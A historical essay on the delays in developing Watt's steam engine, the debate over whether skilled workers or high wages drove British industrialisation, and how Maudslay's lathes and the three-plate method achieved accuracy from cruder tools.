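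Watt wanted Boulton as a partner throughout this time. Boulton was interested but would not commit. Early in 1769 Roebuck offered him the right to make engines for three English counties. Boulton declined because he wanted to make them "for all the world". That November Roebuck offered him a third of the patent for at least £1,000, with a year to decide. Boulton let the offer lapse. He and his friend William Small, a Birmingham physician who wrote to Watt regularly, had put their spare money into another scheme.

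Watt understood their caution. "This is not a trade, but a project", he told Small, and nobody should risk more on a project than he could afford to lose. He also advised Roebuck to accept a low price from Boulton, because the engine's success was still far from certain. Watt needed money to prove that the engine worked, but few people would invest in it before he had done so. The engine already had potential customers. In 1771 Small reported that four or five Cornish copper mines were about to close because coal was so expensive, and that a London company was putting off rebuilding its engine in the hope of getting one of Watt's.

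In August 1772 Watt told Small why he "was obliged for a time to abandon the project". He first cited the expense and loss of time, which had fallen entirely on him because of Roebuck's troubles, and then the difficulties of building the engine, some of which he had not overcome.

Another letter, from November 1772, gives more support to the other side. Roebuck wanted to finish the experiment on a small engine. Watt talked him out of it, partly because Watt had already succeeded at that size, and "it was only in the 18-inch engine that the difficulties appeared". He also wrote that he could carry on the business with little or no capital if he were sure of success, or if he could afford the necessary experiments. Watt therefore thought he needed only enough money to keep trying at full size, where making the parts was hardest.

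A financial crisis in 1772 stopped the canal and ruined Roebuck. Watt wrote that Roebuck's creditors did not value the engine "at a farthing". Boulton, one of those creditors, took over Roebuck's share of the patent. *The Life Of James Watt* says he wrote off a debt of £630 and promised another £1,000 out of the first profits, while Smiles gives the total as about £2,200. Boulton had doubts too, and in March 1773 he called the engine "merely ideal" and said it would take time and money to make it real.

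Money was now available, but Watt was busy elsewhere. He dismantled the Kinneil engine in May 1773 and sent the metal parts to Soho, then spent the autumn surveying the route of the Caledonian Canal. He was still in the Highlands when he heard that his wife was dangerously ill, and she died before he reached home. He moved to Birmingham in May 1774, a journey that Kinneil House's *250 years since James Watt headed south* (2024) commemorates. By then the parts had been at Soho for about a year.

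### What the engine did at Soho

In November 1774 the engine ran better than it ever had at Kinneil, though it did not yet have a Wilkinson cylinder. This is the best test of the two accounts. Boulton said the cylinder was tin, and a letter Roebuck sent him in February 1770 supports this. Roebuck wrote that the Kinneil cylinder now ran true because workmen had hammered it into shape. If it failed, he wrote, "then the cylinder must be made of cast-iron", so it cannot have been cast iron already. He also described two parallel guides that would stop the piston shaking and pushing the soft metal out of shape.

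The same cylinder probably disappointed Watt and Roebuck early in 1770 and worked well in 1774. Several other things had changed. Boulton had better workmen, and Watt could work on the engine full time, although he spent part of that summer on a separate design for a steam-driven wheel. During the Soho trials the solder in his plate condenser gave way, and he replaced the condenser with a simpler drum. Roebuck was surprised that the engine worked, since its materials were flimsy and had stood out in the weather. He told Watt that he had now proved his principles.

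*A treatise on the cornish pumping engine*, a later work, dates the first successful large engine to the end of 1774. It adds that the Cornish mines sent a deputation, which watched the engine and reported well on its use of fuel. If the deputation saw the engine working with its tin cylinder, customers were satisfied before Wilkinson was involved. But the treatise does not date the visit, and the engine had Wilkinson's cylinder by the summer of 1775.

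Those who blame money, time and design can therefore argue that the engine ran without an accurately bored cylinder, and that much of the later saving in coal came from repaired valves and better condensation, with Wilkinson's cylinder already in place. Those who stress accuracy can answer that one engine with a soft 18-inch tin cylinder proves little about the iron cylinders of up to 50 inches that the firm was soon ordering. Nobody tried the tin cylinder with the improved valves and condenser, which would have shown how much accurate boring contributed. The evidence suggests that the engine could work without accurate boring, but that the firm needed it to sell large engines that would last.

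### Whether another founder could have bored the cylinder

Watt had poor results with other founders, but he had not tried all of them. According to Falkirk Local History, Smeaton's new boring mills at Carron did not start work until 1771, so neither of the cylinders that Carron made for Kinneil was bored on them. By then Watt was building a canal and had no money for another cylinder. He never found out whether Smeaton's mill, whose cutter still followed the shape of the casting, could have bored one that was round enough.

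In 1770 Boulton and Small ordered engine castings from Coalbrookdale, using drawings that Watt had sent. The castings were so bad that they threw them aside, and a founder at Bilston, near Birmingham, did no better. These failures seem weak evidence that only Wilkinson could have helped, because Smiles does not say what was wrong with the castings, and they may have been for a small engine to pull canal boats. Smiles does not name the Bilston founder either, and it could even have been Wilkinson, who had his Bradley works there.

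Wilkinson delivered the 18-inch cylinder within months of Boulton's request in early 1775. Smeaton understood the problem, and other founders later copied the solution. But the firm's Soho Foundry took nearly three years in the 1790s to get its big mill working, even with Wilkinson's machine as a guide, and a founder who had to invent the machine might have needed longer. If Boulton had been ready to pay, someone else would probably have supplied good cylinders by about 1780, and the engine would have reached customers a few years later than it did. That delay would have been no longer than the four years or so that the engine stood idle after 1770.

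### The Act of 1775

Boulton hesitated to spend heavily even after the engine ran at Soho. Watt's patent would expire in January 1783, and the firm still had to pay for buildings, tools and more experiments. Smiles says Boulton thought the risk was justified only if the patent lasted considerably longer.

The patent's expiry date mattered because the firm planned to charge for fuel savings. In April 1775 Boulton told a Cornish customer that he would supply an engine for the price of an ordinary one of the same power and guarantee that it would burn half the fuel. In return he wanted the value of any fuel it saved beyond that half. These savings would build up each year, so a short patent would have cut the income from every engine, and those built later would have earned least.

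Mine owners opposed extending Watt's patent because they wanted free use of the engine as soon as possible, and the politician Edmund Burke spoke for them. Parliament nevertheless passed an Act in May 1775 that gave Watt and his partners the sole right to the engine for 25 years. Boulton then agreed to pay for past and future experiments and to advance all the capital, in return for two-thirds of the profits. Watt kept a third and supplied the drawings. Wilkinson's cylinder reached Soho at about the same time, so the effects of the Act and the accurate bore are impossible to separate by date alone.

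The firm supplied its first engine to Wilkinson, for his furnaces at Broseley in Shropshire, and it was ready around the beginning of 1776. According to Smiles, neighbouring ironmasters who had been planning Newcomen engines put off building them until they could see it run. That July Boulton told Watt he would willingly pay two or perhaps three thousand pounds for Watt's third of the rights, though he would rather keep him as a partner.

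## The view that skilled workers were the scarce resource

By 1776 Boulton and Watt had the patent, the money and good cylinders, but they still needed people to make the other parts and assemble each engine. Engines often arrived late, ran unreliably and came with no support after delivery. In *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution*, the economic historians Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda (2020) attribute these problems to a shortage of skilled workers. They also argue that Britain industrialised first because it had more such workers than any other country.

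Britain could have had far more good mechanics than France and still too few to build steam engines, the most complicated large machines of the day. The lead over France would help to explain why the engine came from Britain, but only the shortage could have held British steam power back.

### Between the inventor and the machine

Meisenzahl and Mokyr (2011), in *The Rate and Direction of Invention in the British Industrial Revolution*, sort the people behind new machines into major inventors, "tweakers" and "implementers". Tweakers improved an invention and removed its faults. Implementers built, installed, ran and repaired it, which took great skill but no originality. They had to follow drawings accurately and work out whatever the drawings left out. In Meisenzahl and Mokyr's view, Watt depended on his own staff as well as on Wilkinson's boring. His staff included William Murdoch, James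 Lawson and John Southern. Southern invented an instrument that drew a graph of the work an engine did in each cycle.

On this view, Britain's advantage was in skill rather than ideas. Jacques de Vaucanson, a Frenchman, built a lathe with a slide rest, a holder that guides the cutting tool in place of the worker's hand, around 1750. The English engineer Henry Maudslay made his some forty years later. Another Frenchman, known only as Senot, devised a screw-cutting lathe a few years before Maudslay's of 1797. Nobody in France developed either machine, and Kelly and colleagues take this to mean that France lacked the mechanics to do so. But France may also have lacked buyers. Mokyr (2021), in *'The Holy Land of Industrialism'*, remarks that Vaucanson and others like him spent much of their effort on costly trinkets and other objects for the rich.

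The skill argument also differs from the argument about machine tools. Before such tools were common, a worker shaped an iron part with a hammer and chisel and finished it with a file, much as smiths had done since the Middle Ages. How well the part fitted depended on the worker's skill.

The best early example is Newcomen's engine. The lecturer J. T. Desaguliers wrote in 1744 that Newcomen had only "an imperfect notion" of how to make his pump's valves and buckets until about 1712, when he was working near Birmingham and had the help of its "admirable and ingenious workmen". Desaguliers was writing some thirty years after the event, but if he was right, Newcomen's engine had also needed Birmingham's metalworkers before it could pump a mine, and needed them for parts other than the cylinder.

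Watt told Roebuck in 1765 that the main hindrance in building engines was "always smith-work". He was in Glasgow then, so the remark is weak evidence about Birmingham. Boulton promised him workmen there who would surpass a blacksmith in accuracy as much as a mathematical instrument maker did. Watt still complained after he moved to Birmingham, and called some of the work he got "villainous".

### The part that Soho always made

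Customers could buy most parts of an early Boulton and Watt engine where they liked, but not the cylinder. According to *Connecting the Scientific and Industrial Revolutions* (Kelly and Ó Gráda, 2020), the only other part customers could never supply was the valve chest, which the firm always made at its Soho works.

The valve chest controlled the flow of steam between the boiler, the cylinder and the condenser. Its valves had to shut tightly because a leak there wasted steam even when the cylinder was accurately bored, as the firm had found with Wilkinson's first cylinder in 1775.

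Boulton and Watt therefore controlled the supply of two parts. The cylinder had to be bored on one unusual machine at Bersham, and the valve chest needed workers who could make and fit small, intricate pieces of metal. Kelly and Ó Gráda think Soho could make valve chests easily because Britain had so many instrument makers and watchmakers. If that is right, Soho had skills that its customers lacked, and making valve chests did not limit the firm's output. Boulton and Watt may also have wanted to keep the design to themselves or to protect their reputation from careless local smiths.

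Other parts gave more trouble. Kelly and colleagues report that poor castings were the most common reason early Watt engines performed badly. Boilers were made of many small iron plates riveted together, and engine keepers often had to stop the leaks with oatmeal or dung. To make do with the workers it could get, the firm settled on a standard range of engine sizes, kept spare parts in stock and divided the work into detailed steps, so that no one worker had to master the whole engine.

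### Watchmakers, instrument makers and millwrights

The workers who could make a valve chest mostly came from trades that had developed for other purposes. Mokyr cites an estimate that the real price of an English watch fell by 1.3 per cent a year between 1685 and 1810, or about four-fifths in all. Kelly and Ó Gráda attribute the fall to practice and an increasingly fine division of labour. Instrument makers supplied navigators and surveyors with sextants and theodolites, and engineering workshops later adopted their methods of exact measurement.

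Kelly and Ó Gráda estimate that eighteenth-century England had a third of France's population but at least three times as many instrument makers, or nine times as many per head. They partly blame the French guilds, which allowed a master only one apprentice at a time. English masters could run large workshops and send work out to specialists. Watt, once an instrument maker, bought tools and lathes from John Wyke, a Liverpool clockmaker. As late as 1825 the London engineer John Martineau said that if orders rose he would first hire watch and instrument makers, who needed "a very little practice" to be useful in an engineering works.

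Filing brass pinions did not prepare workers to cast half a ton of iron, however, so engine builders drew on millwrights for the heavy work. Millwrights built water wheels and windmills and the shafts and gears that carried their power. The engineer William Fairbairn recalled that the old millwright could turn, bore and forge, and knew enough arithmetic to calculate the speed and strength of a machine. According to *The Wheels of Change* (2022), the number of such craftsmen grew for centuries as the use of machinery spread, and engineering developed partly out of their profession when steam began to replace the water wheel. Watt wrote in 1794 that most engineers without regular training in the business had come from related trades, and he named millwrights first. Murdoch was a millwright. More than a quarter of 937 innovators listed by the historian Anton Howes had trained as millwrights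 or in similar trades.

Meisenzahl and Mokyr collected information on 759 British mechanics and engineers, leaving out the most famous inventors where they could. They found that most had learned through apprenticeship, with formal schooling playing a minor part. More than 40 per cent never took out a patent, and many relied instead on secrecy or on being first to sell. They admit that their sample favours people successful enough to leave a record, while the skilled workforce as a whole ran to tens of thousands. Because the sample covers only British mechanics, it also cannot show that Britain had more of them than its neighbours.

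For that comparison, they and Mokyr rely on the movement of mechanics between countries. French, Belgian and German manufacturers hired British workers throughout the eighteenth century, although British law forbade skilled workers to emigrate until 1824. Industrial spies almost always travelled to Britain. Kelly and colleagues add that the most skilled workers earned considerably less in England than in France, as one would expect if England had more of them.

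If skilled workers had been the bottleneck for British industry, their pay should have risen faster than labourers' pay once demand took off. Mokyr reports that the gap grew little or not at all after 1750, and concludes that the apprenticeship system trained more people as employers needed them. But in 1791 Boulton begged the London engineer John Rennie to lend him a man for nine days, and Rennie refused because Danish and American recruiters had taken some of his best. An average over many trades could easily hide a shortage of people who knew how to put up a Watt engine, since there were few of them and training took years. So skilled workers were probably scarce at Soho at times, but not in Britain as a whole.

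### Forty-one counties

Kelly and colleagues tested their argument by comparing the 41 counties of England between the 1760s and the 1830s. In that time the textile industry moved from the prosperous south to the poorer north, and they looked for the eighteenth-century features of a county that predicted where the industry would end up.

No record gives the number of mechanics in each county before 1800, but the supply can be estimated from the 1851 census, which lists men by age, occupation and county of birth. Men in their sixties had mostly begun an apprenticeship in the late 1790s or soon after. The share of them who were mechanics or toolmakers shows roughly how much mechanical training their home county had offered about fifty years earlier. A comparison of where these mechanics and toolmakers lived with where they were born suggested that most had trained locally.

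Four features of a county together explained 70 per cent of the variation in the share of men who worked in textiles in 1831: its supply of mechanics, farm labourers' wages in the 1760s, the size of the market within reach, and latitude, which added nothing by itself. Among otherwise similar counties, one with 10 per cent more mechanics had a textile share about a fifth larger, and one with wages 10 per cent lower had a share nearly twice as large. Adding seven more features, including distance from coal, water power, literacy and the number of banks, raised the variation explained only from 70.1 to 71.5 per cent.

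Gloucestershire, for example, dominated English woollen cloth in the mid-eighteenth century but had few mechanics by the 1790s. By 1851 the factories of West Yorkshire had overtaken it.

Cotton mills were already spreading in the 1790s, and they may have turned local boys into mechanics, so the mills may have produced the skill rather than the reverse. Kelly and colleagues therefore used a sign of skill from before the mills, the fee that a family paid to apprentice a son to a watchmaker between 1750 and 1780. Where many metalworkers competed for apprentices, the fee should have been low. When they used only the part of the skill measure that these fees could predict, the estimated effect of skill rose by about half. But the fees were a rough guide to skill, and the margin of error was wide enough to allow an effect half as large as the original estimate or more than twice as large.

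It is also harder to fit into the argument that the number of watchmakers, gunsmiths and locksmiths in a county had little power to predict textile employment. Only the number of mechanics and toolmakers did, and many of those men built textile machines for a living. Kelly and colleagues answer that skills changed quickly, so a machine builder of 1800 may have learned from a master who began by making watch tools. That is plausible, but it can't be confirmed from the census. *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution* (Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda, 2023), the version of the study published in the *Journal of Political Economy*, kept the main conclusion that industry grew where wages had been low and mechanical skill high.

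### Allen's case: dear labour and cheap coal

The economic historian Robert Allen explains the same events by what machines were worth to their buyers. In *The High Wage Economy and the Industrial Revolution*, Allen (2013) argues that British workers were among the best paid in the world, while energy and capital were cheap. A machine that used coal and iron to replace workers could therefore pay for itself in Britain when it would have lost money elsewhere, and nobody would spend money inventing a machine that no one would use. Skill alone gives nobody a reason to build a machine, but Allen accepts that it mattered. He thinks that well-fed and comparatively well-schooled British children grew into the skilled adults that industry needed.

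Allen's main example is the spinning jenny, a hand-powered machine that let one person spin several threads at once. The wool trade needed more and more spinners. If married women had done all the spinning alongside their other work, the trade would have needed a number equal to 62 per cent of all adult women in 1770, up from 18 per cent in 1500. Spinners' earnings rose from a third of a northern building labourer's wage in the early seventeenth century to two-thirds by 1750. Allen calculated the annual return a woman would have earned by buying a jenny at different dates. It would have been under 3 per cent before 1700 and about 33 per cent by the middle of the eighteenth century. He reckons that people needed a return of about 15 per cent to make such a purchase worthwhile.

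The county comparison is a serious problem for Allen's explanation of where in England the mills went, but it does not settle why the inventions were British. If expensive labour encouraged people to adopt machines, the high-wage south should have mechanised first, and Kelly and colleagues say their wage result helps to put such theories to rest. Allen, however, was comparing countries. By his figures for 1700 to 1760, a labourer in London earned three times the cost of bare subsistence, one in northern England only one and a half times, and one in northern Italy just enough to live on. Wages in Lancashire could therefore be low for England and still high for Europe. The two sides also used different wages. Allen's calculations for the jenny rest on what women earned by spinning, while the county study uses what men earned on farms.

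Kelly and colleagues also object that English workers produced more than others, so an hour's work cost no more in England than elsewhere relative to what it produced. In an earlier paper, *Precocious Albion*, Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda listed inventions such as gas lighting and the marine chronometer, which were new or much better products and are hard to explain as ways of saving labour.

Other historians doubt that the wages were high at all. Stephenson (2019), in *Mistaken wages*, argued that London building workers received something other than the day rates Allen used, and that corrected English wages were no higher than those elsewhere in Europe. Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider concluded from earnings records that hand spinners earned little. Allen (2020), in *Spinning their wheels*, replied that many of these records came from schools and charities, whose spinners were unusually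 slow, and did not show how many hours the women had worked. Humphries and Schneider (2020), in *Losing the thread*, answered that Allen misunderstood how spinners worked and had little wage evidence of his own. After adding more records, they still found that spinners earned less than other women workers, and that the way their wages changed over time could not explain the jenny.

That exchange weakens Allen's best example, because his rates of return depend on spinners' pay, but it doesn't affect his general method. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Press release* (2025), Mokyr won half of that year's Nobel memorial prize in economics for identifying what sustained growth through technology requires, and the citation does not mention wages.

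### What this has to do with engines

Allen's reasoning fits steam better than his conclusion does. Collieries with cheap coal could keep using Newcomen's engine, while Cornish mines, where coal was expensive, adopted Watt's. High wages had little to do with the choice, since one pumping engine was replacing another. The price of coal is a better explanation of who bought Watt's engine than the number of skilled workers nearby.

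The county study is weaker evidence about engines than about cloth, because early textile mills made little use of steam. Kelly and colleagues estimate that water supplied about 70 per cent of British industrial power in 1800 and steam about 20 per cent, and at most a quarter of Lancashire's cotton was spun by steam then. Their measure also counts men rather than machines, and most cotton weavers worked by hand until the 1820s. Because the figures for Scotland and Wales are too limited, the comparison leaves out Kinneil, where Watt's cylinder failed, and Bersham, where Wilkinson bored a good one.

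Kelly and colleagues ran the same test on metalworking, the industry closest to engine building, and found that the supply of mechanics made no clear difference. Being near coal mattered, as did being in Staffordshire, Warwickshire or Worcestershire, the old metalworking counties around Birmingham. Employment in metals in those counties was more than three times what their other features would predict. Kelly and colleagues credit skills in forging and smelting that had built up since the sixteenth century. That may be so, but the estimate for these three counties also reflects anything else they shared, such as good ore or established customers.

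Meisenzahl and Mokyr also found that the textile inventors in their sample behaved differently from the rest, and warned that conclusions drawn from textiles are likely to mislead about the whole economy.

The nearest thing to a direct test for steam is *Human Capital Formation During the First Industrial Revolution*, by de Pleijt, Nuvolari and Weisdorf. They counted the steam engines installed in each English county by 1800 and found that counties with more engines had a larger share of skilled workers. To test which caused which, they used the location of Carboniferous rock, because its coal made engines cheaper to run and workers' skills could not have affected where the rock lay. From the differences in engine numbers that geology explained, they concluded that steam had increased the share of skilled workers. In VoxEU's *Human capital formation during first industrial revolution*, they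 suggest that many of these workers had been unskilled farm labourers.

The method has a weakness here, because coal also drew in forges and foundries, which trained skilled workers whether or not they had a steam engine. Kelly and colleagues regard this as coal's main contribution. The result still matters to the question of whether skill was a bottleneck. If engines created skilled jobs and people moved into them, a shortage of skill would have eased as steam spread, at least after some years of training.

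### Wilkinson's success and its spread

Skilled workers could not have bored Wilkinson's cylinders without a better machine. The hammered tin cylinder from Kinneil is about the best that skilled handwork is known to have produced for Watt's engine. Cast iron breaks under the hammer, and nobody is known to have made a 50-inch iron cylinder round enough with files and hand tools. Even a good smith at Carron would have bored a crooked cylinder with the old type of machine, because its cutter had no stiff bar to follow.

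Building the machine took skill, since someone at Bersham had to make a 15-foot iron bar straight and round and fit the sliding head closely to it. But Carron also employed experienced founders and had Smeaton to design its mills, so a general supply of skill does not explain why the machine was built at Bersham. Wilkinson's experience with cannon and his expectation of large orders explain more.

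Skill better explains how the method spread. France got Wilkinson's kind of ironworking by hiring his brother William to set up cannon foundries and furnaces. Meisenzahl and Mokyr give his salary as 60,000 livres a year, which was roughly £2,500 at the exchange rates of the time, or about twelve times what Watt had earned on the Monkland Canal. William also knew about the machines, so we can't tell from his salary how much France was paying for his skill and how much for his knowledge of their design.

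At Soho the firm already knew the design, but Peter Ewart and William Murdoch spent nearly three years getting its big boring mill to work. Both men were millwrights, and most of the trouble came from the shafts and gears, which were millwrights' work.

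## How tools came to be more accurate than the tools that made them

Wilkinson's mill bored straight cylinders because its bar was straight, and someone at Bersham had made that bar with tools cruder than the mill. Every machine tool raises the same question of how it can be more accurate than the tools that made it. A lathe spins metal against a cutter, and any error in the lathe's guides or screws ends up in the metal. Kelly and Ó Gráda point out that machine tools could be no more accurate than the gauges and adjustment screws used to set them. If each machine copies the faults of the one before and adds some of its own, accuracy should get worse with time.

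Kelly and Ó Gráda estimate that astronomers' measurements became 10,000 times more accurate between the sixteenth and early nineteenth centuries. Craftsmen achieved this by arranging their work so that errors cancelled out or grew large enough to see and remove.

### Maudslay and the slide rest

Henry Maudslay, whose workshop trained many of the best British toolmakers, started work at twelve, filling cartridges at the Woolwich Arsenal. At about eighteen he was such a good smith that the London lockmaker Joseph Bramah hired him to build machines for making a patent lock. According to *Henry Maudslay & the Pioneers of the Machine Age* (Cantrell and Cookson, 2002), he left in 1797 when Bramah refused him a rise, and set up on his own.

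Most turners of the time steadied the tool on a bar and pressed it against the spinning work by hand, so the shape of the part depended on their grip. With a slide rest, the turner winds a screw that moves the tool along straight guides. Cantrell and Cookson trace a form of the slide rest back to the fifteenth century, though popular histories often credit Maudslay with inventing it. French ornamental turners used slide rests in the eighteenth century, and Roe notes that the French encyclopedia of 1772 has a clear illustration of one. Dutch gun-boring mills at the Arsenal had them from the early 1780s, so Maudslay probably saw one as a boy.

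The legend that Maudslay invented the slide rest seems to have grown from loose wording. In 1806 the mathematician Olinthus Gregory wrote that Maudslay had "contrived" a curious slide-tool. In 1841 Maudslay's former assistant James Nasmyth wrote that "to him we are certainly indebted for the slide rest". Nasmyth later told Smiles that calling Maudslay the inventor would give him too much credit, but Smiles still wrote of "Maudslay's invention". Maudslay never claimed to have invented it, and in 1848 his partner Joshua Field credited him only with bringing the slide rest into general use throughout his factory.

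Maudslay improved the slide rest. With his early version, the turner had to unclamp the whole device and move it along the bed to reach the next part of a long bar. His later version ran the full length of the lathe, driven by a long screw geared to the spindle that turned the work.

### The lathes of about 1797 and 1800

Roe dates Maudslay's first screw-cutting lathe to a few years before 1800, Cantrell and Cookson to about 1797, and the Science Museum Group's catalogue entry, *Henry Maudslay's original screw-cutting lathe, c.1800*, to slightly later. Its bed has two parallel triangular bars about three feet long. The headstock, which holds and turns the work, sits on one bar, and the slide rest rides on both. The bars' sloping sides keep the slide rest from shifting sideways.

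A small screw on the slide rest moves the tool towards the work, and its dial shows how deep the cut is. The *lead screw*, a long screw between the bars, moves the tool a fixed distance for each turn of the work. It has four threads to the inch. At first Maudslay changed the thread he was cutting by swapping the lead screw, which was held by a coupling with two jaws. Later he added change wheels, a set of gears with different numbers of teeth, which are now missing.

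The lathe of about 1800 looks much more modern. By Roe's account, it has a cast-iron bed and a lead screw with 30 threads to the inch that stays in place. A support behind the work keeps a thin rod from bending away from the tool. Roe counted 28 change wheels with 15 to 50 teeth, though Grace's Guide's *Henry Maudslay* mentions only 26. The lathe is only 14 inches long. Science Museum Group's *Model of screw-cutting lathe with associated tools* describes it as a model for a machine perhaps two or three metres long, on which a labourer would have turned the work with a capstan wheel while the machinist controlled the depth of cut.

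To cut a screw with 100 threads to the inch, the finest of the samples that Roe saw beside the lathe, the machinist has to make the tool move a hundredth of an inch for each turn of the work. He puts the 15-tooth change wheel on the spindle and the 50-tooth one on the lead screw, so each turn of the work gives the lead screw 15/50, or three-tenths, of a turn. A full turn of the lead screw moves the tool a thirtieth of an inch, so three-tenths of a turn moves it a hundredth. The wheel between the two connects them without changing the ratio.

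Roe credits Maudslay with the idea of using one lead screw to cut many pitches (the distance from one thread to the next), which may be too generous. In 1793 Samuel Bentham, the naval engineer, patented the general idea of using cogged wheels to connect the tool's advance to the turning of the work. Jesse Ramsden, a London instrument maker, is said to have built a small lathe with change wheels in 1775, but Roe could find no drawing or description of it. *Early Lathes*, on Grace's Guide, also lists a lathe from James Watt's workshop that could cut several pitches. Maudslay seems to have been the first to combine the parts in a strong metal machine that other engineers copied.

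Errors in a lathe's guides matter more in some directions than in others, which helped the early builders. On a bar with a radius of one inch, a bend in the guides that moves the tool a hundredth of an inch towards the bar makes the radius a hundredth of an inch too small at that place. If the same bend moves the tool up or down instead, the radius changes by only about 0.00005 inch, because the tool still cuts at almost the same distance from the centre. A builder who got the guides straight in one direction could therefore leave errors in the other and still turn accurate bars.

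George Escol Sellers, an American engineer who visited Maudslay's works in 1832, called the older lathe "the father of all lathes" but thought that the lathes there lacked weight, strength and firmness.

### A screw with no screw to copy

Change wheels altered the pitch of the screw being cut but could not make it more accurate than the lead screw. The tool has to travel a foot to cut a foot of thread, whatever the gears, so any error in that foot of the lead screw passes into the new screw. Maudslay therefore first needed an accurate screw that was not copied from an existing one.

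Earlier mechanics had marked threads out by hand. Roe describes how Anthony Robinson, a workman at the Soho works, made a screw seven feet long and six inches thick. He wrapped paper round a smooth cylinder, took it off, ruled slanting lines on it and put it back. He marked the lines on the metal by punching dots through the paper, joined the dots with a file and cut out the metal between the lines with hammer and chisel. Then he cast a nut of lead and tin round the rough screw, fixed cutters to the nut and turned it round the screw with levers. The nut gripped many turns of the thread at once, so the cutters followed the average of those turns and removed some of the errors in each.

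Maudslay tried several methods of cutting screw threads and preferred a machine with an inclined knife, which he devised around 1800. A soft cylinder of wood, tin or brass turned between two points while a crescent-shaped blade pressed into it at a slight angle. Because of the angle, the blade pushed the cylinder steadily along as it turned, and a second tool on a small slide deepened the blade's groove into a thread.

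The thread's pitch equals the cylinder's circumference times the tangent of the knife's angle. Ten threads to the inch on a half-inch cylinder require an angle of a little over 3.6 degrees, and an error of one-sixtieth of a degree would change the pitch by about half a per cent. Maudslay set the angle with a large graduated wheel and a fine screw.

This was a better kind of error than Robinson's. A thread marked out by hand is too long in some places and too short in others. As long as the knife stayed at the same angle and did not slip, it cut a thread with the same pitch all along, even if that pitch was slightly wrong. A steady error is also easy to find, because it adds up. An error of half of one per cent is 0.0005 inch on a single thread, too small to see, but over a foot of screw it comes to 0.06 inch, which can be seen with a good rule. Maudslay could then have corrected the knife's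 angle, though no source describes him doing so. He made hundreds of screws on the machine and used the best for his lathe.

Maudslay put the soft screws into his lathe as temporary lead screws and used them to cut permanent ones in harder steel, according to the Science Museum Group's *Machine-Screw thread making tool, by Henry Maudslay*.

His most impressive screw was five feet long and two inches thick, with 50 threads to the inch. Its nut was a foot long and held 600 threads. The nut's position depends on the average position of those threads, so if each one sits slightly too far forward or back at random, errors in opposite directions cancel. If the errors were wholly independent, the average would vary only about one twenty-fourth as much as a single thread (the square root of 600 is about 24). The real gain was probably smaller, because neighbouring threads tend to share errors and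 a new nut touches only the highest spots. A long nut also cannot correct a pitch that is wrong by the same amount along the whole screw.

Smiles, whom Cantrell and Cookson follow, says that astronomers used the screw at Greenwich to mark out the scales of their instruments, and that it won a government award of £1,000. Nasmyth wrote that the divisions it made were visible only under a microscope. His claim is about how close together the marks were, and nobody seems to have published a test of how evenly they were spaced.

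### Why flat plates come in threes

A lathe bed and the sliding valve of a steam engine both need flat surfaces. To test a surface, a fitter spreads a thin film of colour on a very flat metal plate, called a *surface plate*, and rubs the part against it. The colour comes off on the part's high spots, which he scrapes down before testing again. This method copies the flatness of the plate, so the first plate must be made flat in some other way.

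Checking that plates are flat by fitting them together takes three plates. Science Museum Group's *Two Whitworth surface plates 6" x 4" in box* explains that a slightly domed plate will fit perfectly against one with a matching hollow, so both will look flat. A little algebra shows that a third plate exposes the fault.

Call the plates A, B and C. Let *a* be the height of plate A's surface above a perfect plane at some point, and *b* and *c* the heights of the other two at the points that meet it. The heights are negative where the surface is hollow. If A and B touch everywhere when one lies face down on the other, then every high spot on one meets an equally deep hollow on the other:

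*a* + *b* = 0

If B also fits C, and A also fits C, then:

*b* + *c* = 0 and *a* + *c* = 0

From the first equation, *b* = −*a*. Putting that into the second gives *c* = *a*, so A and C have the same shape. The third equation then becomes 2*a* = 0, so *a*, *b* and *c* must all be zero.

Suppose A is domed by two thousandths of an inch. B fits A, so it is hollow by two thousandths, and C fits B, so it is also domed by two thousandths. When the fitter lays A on C, the two domes touch in the middle and leave a gap of four thousandths at the edges, twice the error of A or C alone. The colour comes off only in the middle. The fitter scrapes the middles of A and C, fits B to them again, and repeats the process until all three pairs match.

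Charles Holtzapffel, a London lathe maker, published instructions for this work, reprinted on the website Chest of Books as *Instructions For Originating Straight Edges And Trial Plates Or Planometers*. He told fitters to change from the file to the scraper once the plates were close to flat. Glare from the bright metal hid the small patches of colour, so he also advised setting up a sheet of white paper on a frame, tilted towards the worker, with a candle behind it at night.

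The algebra leaves out one detail. A plate laid face down on another is reversed, so its left side meets the other plate's right. Because of this, some twisted shapes can pass all three comparisons. Jim Ash demonstrates this with three squares of paper in *Whitworth's Method of Generating Accurate Surfaces*. Each square is marked "high" at its upper left and lower right corners and "low" at the other two, like a saddle. When any square is folded over onto another, every high corner meets a low one. Three plates with this shape would all fit each other, but none would be flat.

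Turning one plate through 90 degrees brings the high corners together and exposes the twist. One shape passes this test too, although Ash looked for one and thought he could prove that there was none. In this shape, each plate has eight slices, like a cake, alternately high and low (a height proportional to *xy*(*x*² − *y*²) does this). When the plates are face to face, each high slice meets a low one. A quarter turn moves each high slice to where another high slice was, so the plates still fit. A 45-degree turn exposes the error.

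Opticians who test glass flats have the same difficulty. Ai and Wyant (2016), in *Absolute testing of flats decomposed to even and odd functions*, compare three flats in eight positions, turning one of them by 180, 90 and 45 degrees. They split each flat's shape into parts, according to whether each part stays the same or changes sign when reversed left to right and top to bottom. The part that changes sign under both reversals, as the saddle and the eight slices do, is the hardest to recover. An error with twice as many slices would survive even the 45-degree turn, so finer ripples need smaller turns. A fitter could deal with much of this by turning and sliding iron plates in many directions.

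The method works without any flat object to start from. *Self-Calibration*, by Evans, Hocken and Estler, surveys many other ways to measure a part accurately without an outside reference. For flatness, *The testing of plane surfaces*, a Royal Society paper, held that "there is only one way of originating a true plane", which was to make it in triplicate.

The algebra is still in use. *Sub-nanometer flattening of a 45-cm long, 45-actuator x-ray deformable mirror* (2014) describes testing an X-ray mirror with an interferometer, which uses light waves to compare a surface with a reference flat. The reference had errors of its own, so the researchers compared three flats, two at a time, and worked out the shape of each along one line. The correction was about five nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) either way, considerably larger than the errors they wanted to detect in the mirror.

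### Whether Whitworth invented the method

Many accounts credit the three plates to Joseph Whitworth, a mechanic from Stockport who worked for Maudslay from about 1826 to 1828 and became Britain's leading toolmaker. He made a set of plates at home in his own time, and a colleague, John Hampson, reportedly looked at them and said, "Aye! Tha's done it." Whitworth explained the method to the British Association in Glasgow in 1840. The plate he showed there had ribs on its back and rested on three bearing faces, according to the Royal Society's *Hexagonal surface plate*. With three points of support the plate could not rock, so an uneven bench would not have twisted it.

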